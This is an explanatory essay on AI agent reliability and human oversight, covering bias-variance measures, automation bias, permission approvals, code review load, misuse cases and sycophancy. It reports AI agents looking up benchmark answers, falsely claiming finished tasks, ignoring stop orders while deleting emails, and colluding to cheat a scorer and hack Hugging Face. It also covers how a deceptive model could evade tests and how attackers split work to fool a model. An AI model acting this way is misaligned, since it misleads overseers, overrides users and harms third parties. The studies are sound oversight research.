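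An earlier version of the consistency measure gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same result. Four readers found this mistake, and the team corrected it before final publication. The corrected formula measures consistency in the observed runs rather than estimating an underlying rate, so its scores are slightly too high. For example, Agent B, whose true score is 0.64, would average 0.71 with five runs per task.

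Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, connected the model to its tools in only one way on each, and relied on a language model to judge rule-breaking. They leave safety out of the overall average because a good average can hide a rare catastrophe. The sample is also far too small to measure rare failures. Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs, and an agent that broke no rules in 130 independent runs could still break one about 2% of the time. American aviation regulators, by comparison, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

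The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The team had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8, and developers have since released stronger models, so these results describe the trend up to about mid-2026.

### What kind of error remains

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the errors that remain in capable models look more like A's or more like B's. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and a version appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, they split a model's error into two parts:

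error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and collected at least 30 answers to every question, so their variance measures how much a single trained model's answers differ from run to run.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the freely downloadable Qwen3 models, which come in several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems from the benchmark SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. For multiple-choice questions, the measure uses the probabilities the model gives each answer, and three ways of calculating it led to similar results.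 For programming, it uses which tests the model's code passes.

The clearest result is that, in every setting, error-incoherence rose with how long a model reasoned about a question or how many actions it took. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared answers to the *same* question, splitting them at the median length. The longer half had markedly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was nearly the same in both halves.

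That comparison rules out the simplest explanation, but not others. On some questions, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long argument can lead to any of them. The question itself would then make longer answers vary more, whatever the model. Since the two halves were about equally accurate, a supervisor can't use unusual length to spot a wrong answer.

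Giving a model a larger reasoning budget has a different effect from letting it think for longer on its own. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think the extra budget may help models go back and correct mistakes, though companies don't publish how their budgets work.

Small errors also add up over a long task. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of making an error at each step and never recovers, it completes 10 steps without error about 90% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. An agent that notices and corrects its errors does much better, so its success depends heavily on whether its actions can be reversed.

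### Larger models and averaged answers

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of general-knowledge questions. On the easy questions, their remaining errors also became less scattered. But on the hardest questions, the share of error due to scatter stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

The team found a clearer trend in an artificial task. They trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as the networks learning the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

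Their third piece of evidence is a survey from a blog post by a member of the team, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), which set out the "hot mess" theory that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explained their behaviour. The entities that one group considered more intelligent were generally those that the other considered less coherent. These rankings record the opinions of eleven people and are weak evidence of how AI systems will fail.

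With o4-mini on science questions, averaging *E* answers divided the variance by *E* and left the bias unchanged, as the theory predicts. Averaging ten answers, for example, removes 90% of the variance. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent usually can't reset the world between attempts.

### What critics say the ratio leaves out

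*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, accepts that error-incoherence may increase with the length of a task but disputes most of the paper's other claims. RobertM thinks the paper emphasises the results that suit its thesis, since larger models were equally or less incoherent in most of the experiments on model size. In Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

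His more basic complaint is that a ratio doesn't measure how much error there is. A model with a tiny bias and a small variance counts as extremely incoherent even though it almost always achieves its goal, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent.

He is right about this, as an example with pass/fail tasks shows. Suppose a model's success rate on every task rises from 80% to 99%. Its outcome consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.96. Its error-incoherence also rises, from 0.8 to 0.99, because the model would now succeed on a second try after almost any failure. Most users would call the improved model far more predictable, but a reader who takes "incoherence" in its everyday sense would conclude that it had become less so.

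Members of the team replied under RobertM's post, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what they had measured. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". The team members also agreed that some of their writing, especially a hastily written blog post, had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and they revised it.

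They defended the main findings, saying that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three kinds of evidence on size, the artificial task and the survey, and that the link with task length was very robust. One of them added that companies are working hard to reduce total error but making no meaningful effort to change how it divides into bias and variance. He trusted measured trends over thought experiments for extrapolating to far more capable systems. Trends in total error have held up well as models have grown, which is a fair argument for taking this approach seriously. But the trend in incoherence with size changes direction from one experiment to another, so there isn't yet a stable trend to extrapolate.

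### Harder tasks use up the gains

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability will improve without separate work as models become more accurate, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They accept the point about perfect accuracy, but say that current models are far from it on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

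The objection is stronger when a company gives its agent the same work every year. If the agent goes from solving 80% of refund requests to solving 99.9%, customers will see a much more predictable service, however the ratio of bias to variance changes. But companies tend to use better models for more ambitious work. An agent that used to only sort suppliers' emails might now negotiate with the suppliers. The tasks then get longer and harder, and both studies suggest that predictability improves least on such tasks. People may therefore keep encountering the same amount of unpredictability, because they keep giving models tasks near the limit of the models' abilities.

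Unreliability matters less when a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability, because a person reviewed the output. They recommend stricter requirements for agents that act alone.

### Accidents or steady misalignment

Hägele and colleagues compare failures caused by variance to industrial accidents, and failures caused by bias to misalignment. Because failures on the longest tasks were mostly due to variance, they expect advanced AI to cause accidents sometimes but to be less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. In an example from the team's blog post, quoted by RobertM, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

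If they are right, that would be good news in one respect, because the effects of a steady wrong goal can build up over many steps and many copies of a system, while random slips partly cancel out. If 1,000 customers ask copies of agent B for the same thing, about 100 will get a failure. The number will nearly always be between 80 and 120, so the company can plan for refunds and repairs. With agent A, either none of the customers will get a failure or all 1,000 will.

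The two kinds of error correspond only loosely to the two kinds of danger, though. Bias often has nothing to do with a wrong goal. A coding agent that fails a test in 30 different ways on 30 runs has no variance on that test, only bias, because the measure records only that it failed. RobertM makes a similar point about the artificial task, where the smallest networks had a large bias because they lacked ability rather than because they had a different goal.

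Misalignment can also look like variance. RobertM objects that the paper assumes away the possibility of a scheming model. A member of the team replied that such a model would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true if the tests give it an opportunity to do so. But a deceptively aligned model would behave well in tests, and the researchers would see only its unintentional mistakes. If it sabotaged one task in a hundred, chosen at random to avoid suspicion, almost all of the resulting error would count as variance. So a high share of variance in ordinary errors is some evidence about how models usually fail, but weak evidence against scheming.

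Hägele and colleagues also make an important assumption about goals. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = bias from missing the training goal + bias from a wrong training goal

They believe that the second part of bias was negligible in their tasks, where the right answer or the passing test was exactly what they wanted, but it may not be negligible in real training. As models become more capable, scatter and the first part of bias could both shrink towards zero, leaving only the error that comes from the goal itself. The team therefore thinks its results make it more important to study badly specified goals and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

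As a small example, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton report that when they audited their GAIA setup, they found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted the benchmark's answers. They blocked the sites they knew of and deleted the answers from files the agents could open. An agent that always looked up the answer would have scored close to 100% for both accuracy and consistency, and a majority vote among its copies would have confirmed every answer.

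## Can people oversee systems they cannot predict?

The Princeton team reviewed what the agents had done and found that some had looked up their answers. Accuracy and consistency scores would not have exposed this. Managing use relies heavily on this kind of oversight, but supporters of predictable AI doubt that people can do it unless they know roughly when a system will fail. Researchers have tested parts of both claims, mostly in medicine and programming.

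An overseer has four jobs, and an unpredictable system makes each of them harder:

1. Noticing. She has to look at the right moment, and if failures come without warning, any moment could be the right one.
2. Understanding. She has to work out what the system did and what will follow from it. This is quick for a familiar kind of failure and can take hours for a new one.
3. Judging. She has to decide whether the system is wrong or she is, since a surprising action may be better than the one she expected.
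4. Acting. She needs the authority to stop the system, a control that really stops it, and enough time to use it.

If she succeeds at each of the four jobs 80% of the time, given that she succeeded at the earlier ones, she stops only about 41% of the failures (0.8⁴).

### Failures that look like successes

Agents rarely tell users when they have failed. *CURA* (2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer and fully solves about four tasks in five. The agent ended 64 of its 71 failed runs by claiming to have finished the job, and it never declared a failure.

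People often don't find such failures on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects, which are mistakes that produce no error message. They missed them because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could settle whether the code was right. If an agent writes a function to split a restaurant bill, a generic check is to run it and see that a number comes out. A better check is to split £10 between three people and see what happens to the odd penny.

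The CURA monitor uses an agent's behavior rather than its claims. It gave a median warning of 31 steps, or about two and a half minutes if each step took five seconds. Some of its success may come from identifying which tasks are hard, because it also estimates the risk before the agent's first action. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, they found almost no early signal.

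### Spotting a wrong answer

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether people can check language models. The team studied 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, and also asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct, incorrect or evasive. They were looking for a safe region, meaning a level of difficulty at which models seldom erred or people caught the errors.

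They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams can be hard to solve but are easy to check, since someone who can't unscramble "ngiotuq" can still compare it with "quoting" letter by letter. On other tasks, people often accepted wrong answers, even when they could see that the question was difficult. Newer models made this worse by giving plausible wrong answers where older ones had given no usable answer. Zhou and colleagues warned that relying on human oversight is hazardous where the truth is critical.

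Those models are now several generations old, and most of the participants weren't experts. Later studies have found the same weakness. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. They also reported an overwhelming workload, which may have led them to use these shortcuts. The anagram result suggests that people can oversee a model without predicting its errors if its answers are easy to check, but most useful work is harder to check than an anagram.

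### Automation bias

Even people who can do the task themselves may defer to a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice and discount evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

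These radiologists had the skill to judge the images and the authority to reject the suggestion, but they lacked a reason to distrust this particular one. A good forecast would have given them that reason. The study supports the case for predictability, though the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made them wrong far more often than a hospital would accept.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern in a larger simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy to well below the level people reached without advice.

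*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four gave experts tasks that suited their work, while several of the nine paid crowdworkers to judge matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three of the nine also gave experts realistic tasks, and they found much weaker bias. People probably check more carefully when they care about the outcome, although the radiologists show that experts can still fail badly.

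*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides some reassuring evidence from a trial in real clinics. Researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments, but their classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. That makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

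### Does adding a person help?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by roughly 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). The combination did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

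Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They report that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but again worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperforms about 70% of people without it but scores below about 64% of the results that the better partner gets alone.

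Only 171 of the results allow the second comparison, and results vary greatly between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the researchers found the same pattern in 2024 in an almost entirely different set of studies.

A little algebra shows why a person can make a good system worse. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The person corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. Together they do better than the AI alone only if

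(1 − *a*)*c* > *as*.

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person overseeing it improves its accuracy only if she corrects wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which she spoils right ones. At 99%, the ratio has to be more than 99. So as the system improves, she has to become much more selective about which answers she changes.

If a forecast gave her a good list of risky cases, she could leave the others alone, and *s* would fall. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. That is a difference of 960 reviews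 per 10,000 tasks, presumably because the first system's failures were harder to pick out.

People can also make too little use of a good system. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Like the radiologists who followed bad advice, these doctors, who got little out of good advice, struggled to tell when to trust the system.

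These experiments weight all errors equally. An overseer who slightly lowers the average score could still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster, so studies of dangerous actions are more relevant to safety.

### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask for permission before they act. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well this protects people who work outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond them.

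Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of the unauthorised ones. Nearly all of them allowed a phone call to the airport, which a real user might welcome. Excluding that call, they still let through 32%. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

In a second group, an AI model screened the actions first and showed people only ten, including all seven that went too far. This is close to what supporters of predictability want, since the screening narrowed down where people had to look. But a forecast helps only if people act on it, and they still approved those seven actions 46% of the time. A more explicit warning might have worked better, since the prompts described each action neutrally and didn't explain when one fell outside the task.

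A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and later approved 67% of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. They blocked 40% of all unauthorised actions, compared with 60% for people who approved every action individually, yet they felt just as much in control. Yan put all the last recruits in the group with rules, so the groups weren't fully randomised.

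Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger experiment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

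The classifier also caught nearly everything the testers caught. It blocked 937 commands, including all but six of the 143 that the testers refused. Adding the human check to the automated one would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people let its agents run for longer, so independent researchers should repeat the study. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. This difference may not be due to the mode itself, because users choose their own mode and the systems may flag milder behaviour in one mode than in the other.

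Even allowing generously for all this, 13.6% is a very poor result. It is evidence against managing use by having a person click "approve" before each action, but not against restricted permissions or backups, which don't depend on anyone's attention. Auto mode is a control outside the agent, of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but its value depends on how predictably the classifier works. The classifier missed 11% of these commands, and 7% of the synthetic attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, even after Anthropic strengthened it.

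### Time and authority to stop it

An overseer who recognises a problem may still be unable to do anything about it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts incidents like this by what went wrong between the agent and the user. In 54 of 60 incidents in which people failed to catch an error, they regained control late or not at all, sometimes because the agent had finished before anyone could react. In another 42 incidents, somebody tried to intervene. In 25 of those, the agent received the user's objection but carried on or escalated. In the other 17, which involved more autonomous agents, people tried to interrupt the agent but didn't regain control. A collection of incidents contains only failures, so it can't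 show how often intervention works.

The 25 cases support the second strategy because these users, like Lemkin during his freeze, relied on the model to obey them. But a company can put the stop control outside the model, for instance by cancelling the agent's access to the database. Delays such as the one-day hold on the invoice agent's payments likewise give people time to intervene, however quickly and unpredictably the agent acts.

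### Twice as much to review

Oversight also takes staff. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer, and ten months later the company had roughly achieved it.

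The developers' total output rose 3.1-fold, partly because there were more of them, while the number of people reviewing changes rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to check, and the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
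| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. But there were 3.1 times as many changes, and the share that no second person looked at rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold.

So far, replacing human reviews with automated ones doesn't seem to have hurt the company's code. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and neither did the rate of follow-up fixes after AI-written changes. The automated reviews may have replaced the human ones well enough, or the human reviews may never have prevented many of the errors that lead to reversals. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages, and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, so they can rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a gradual decline.

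The drop in review seems to come more from volume than from special trust in AI. When changes by the same author in the same month were compared, AI-written ones were as likely as others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in more than 2,000 open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. In another open-source study, *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that people made with AI closed without explicit review.

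A company can hire more reviewers, but if agents keep getting cheaper and people don't, reviewing a fixed share of the work will take up more and more of the budget. The company will eventually have to choose what to leave unread, which requires some ability to predict where the dangerous errors are. A rule that only requires human approval wouldn't help much, since a reviewer can satisfy it by approving without comment.

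### Systems that rarely fail

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examines industrial control rooms and similar workplaces, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and an operator who seldom does the job loses the skill needed to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems might need the most investment in training their operators.

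Research in aviation, medicine and the military later supported the claim about attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed complacency to how people divide their attention. People skip checks most often when they have other demanding tasks.

The same thing now seems to happen with AI agents. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so people learn to stop reading them. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's usage data, reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that people give it more freedom as they gain experience.

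In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing coding agents caught silent defects more often right after a visible failure. Much of that advantage disappeared if the agent did one task correctly in between.

Complacency can cancel part of the benefit of a more reliable system, but rarely all of it. Suppose a system's failure rate falls from 10% to 1%. Even if its supervisor stops checking altogether, she misses failures in at most 1% of tasks. More failures would go uncaught than before only if she had previously caught more than 90% of them, and the people in these experiments caught far fewer.

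The calculation depends on the work and the stakes staying the same. If the company reacts to the lower failure rate by giving the system access to its live databases, each remaining failure could do far more damage. The rare failures may also be the strangest ones, which an out-of-practice supervisor is least able to understand. So better reliability is usually worth having, but it's a poor reason to rely on the supervisor to handle the remaining failures.

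### What makes oversight better

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists several changes to the way people work with AI that helped in earlier experiments. One is to have people make their own decision before they see the AI's, which reduces over-reliance. A radiologist, for example, would rate the mammogram before seeing the AI's suggestion. This adds time, though, and it doesn't suit an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour.

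The evidence on AI explanations is mixed. In the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with an AI outperformed people working alone by a larger margin when the AI explained itself. But explanations can also make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. They seem to reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. For example, a lawyer can look up the exact contract clause a model cites, but three fluent paragraphs about the contract's purpose may sound convincing without giving the lawyer anything to check.

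The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An interface that lets people approve or reject a suggestion with one click is therefore better than one that opens a form when they reject it.

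Asking fewer questions may help, but Yan's results suggest that it isn't enough. The group with rules saw 11 requests on average instead of 18 and still approved more of the bad ones. What people are asked to approve probably matters more than how often they are asked. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of requests for individual actions but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts. Some of those rejections surely reflect a preference for a different design, not a concern about danger, but people are clearly reading the plans. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted to know whether an action was allowed, whether it matched what they had asked for, and whether they could undo it.

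Less evidence supports training users. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from a language model when they are also trained to use AI. Since people have been found to check more carefully after a visible failure, a company could also occasionally insert a harmless fake of a dangerous command, as Anthropic did in its study, and tell users when they miss it.

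People may need this kind of practice more as automatic checks improve. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a programmer who leaves everything else to auto mode will start those reviews with little recent experience of saying no.

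## How much harm starts with users and how much with the systems

Each strategy is worth little if the harm it prevents is rare. By late 2026, spies and fraudsters had used AI systems against other people, and AI agents had broken into a company and a government website without being told to. The two kinds of harm are hard to compare because researchers know about misuse mainly from experiments and from companies' reports on their customers, and about unexpected behaviour mainly from tests that went wrong.

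### A laboratory trial of misuse

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task, often a dangerous one, with AI than without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such study in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

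Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. Too few people succeeded to rule out a large effect in either direction. AI might have cut the chance of success to a quarter or more than doubled it, since the ratio between the two rates could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate they saw without AI, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

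Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the group with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, and it therefore deserves less weight than a planned one.

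A 1.4-fold gain would raise a 1 in 1,000 chance of success to only 1.4 in 1,000, but the danger also depends on how many people try. Participants with AI started more of the tasks and got further through them, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The models were less helpful because they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that novices may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A more reliable model would presumably have helped these people more, and it would also help someone who intended harm.

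The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to join the steps into one project, but harder because they could work only in fixed sessions and had just four hours' training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. A trained biologist could spot more of a model's errors, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to be public.

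### Espionage and fraud

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

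The attackers told the model that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and they gave it the job in small pieces. Narayanan and Kapoor had described a similar situation, in which the attacker decides what the model sees. Coordinating the pieces took extra work that might have deterred some attackers, but this group built software to do it.

Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work, so its users had to check its results. Anthropic regarded this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic published little technical evidence, so hardly anyone outside the company can confirm the details.

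Fraud demands much less from a model. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) describes cases that OpenAI found among its own users. One group used ChatGPT to write advertisements and promotional text for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, and OpenAI thinks it probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Others posed as law firms and approached people who had already lost money to fraud. The user of an account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement planned a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the model behaved unexpectedly; in the dating scam, it wrote advertisements as it would for an honest dating service.

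### Persuasion, flattery and dependence

Language models can influence people whether or not anyone means them to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than laypeople, professional canvassers, the winners of a persuasion tournament and world-championship debaters. The AI systems remained more persuasive even when the experts chose their topics, did research in advance, practised for hours and could earn a £1,000 bonus.

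AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that also found that facts were the main source of influence, while studies disagree about how much tailoring messages to the individual adds. The ability to persuade is hard to train away because a model that offers fewer relevant facts is also less useful to everyone else, so limits on speed and volume look more promising.

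Flattery can do harm even when the AI hasn't been given a side to argue, as it was in those experiments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, including some that involved deceiving others. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. People who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured people's intentions just after the conversation, not how many relationships suffered.

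That preference can become a training problem. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users posted examples of ChatGPT applauding dangerous decisions. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI said that short-term feedback had influenced the update too much. The company hadn't intended to make the model flattering, and the users weren't misusing it. They had liked flattering answers, and training on their feedback produced more of them.

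The evidence on dependence is weaker. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the use.

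Press reports describe far worse outcomes. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* links ChatGPT to delusions, stalking, suicides and a murder-suicide in which a man killed his mother. These deaths may be the gravest harm in the evidence, but individual stories can't show how many of these people would have come to harm without ChatGPT.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of unexpected behaviour is the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Two accounts agree on most of what followed: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an investigation by three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It went roughly like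 this:

1. Some agents had tasks that appeared to be impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test.
2. Agents that were stuck found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal software service they all used. About 1,200 of them eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
3. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they believed that the scorer would also check *how* they had got them.
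4. They looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and some hoped that data on Hugging Face would show how it worked.
5. One agent found Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed online. About 700 agents joined the attack, which reached dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

The agents gained nothing from this, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they reached an answer. They also weren't trying to cause damage for its own sake. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

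Some of this was predictable, because researchers have known for at least a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well. But few people would have predicted that hundreds of isolated agents would organise themselves, hand out assignments and sometimes hurt their own chances of success in order to gather information for the group. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating carried over from training agents to work in teams. According to its records, unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the test's infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs behind the model, and training rewarded some of the cheating.

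Some agents read the messages, concluded that the others were hacking a real company, and left without taking part. One agent recognised that it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

OpenAI's staff also had several chances to stop it, as there were warning signs weeks earlier (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. The people who led the response to a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board. They rebuilt the affected service, accidentally erasing the messages, and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate.

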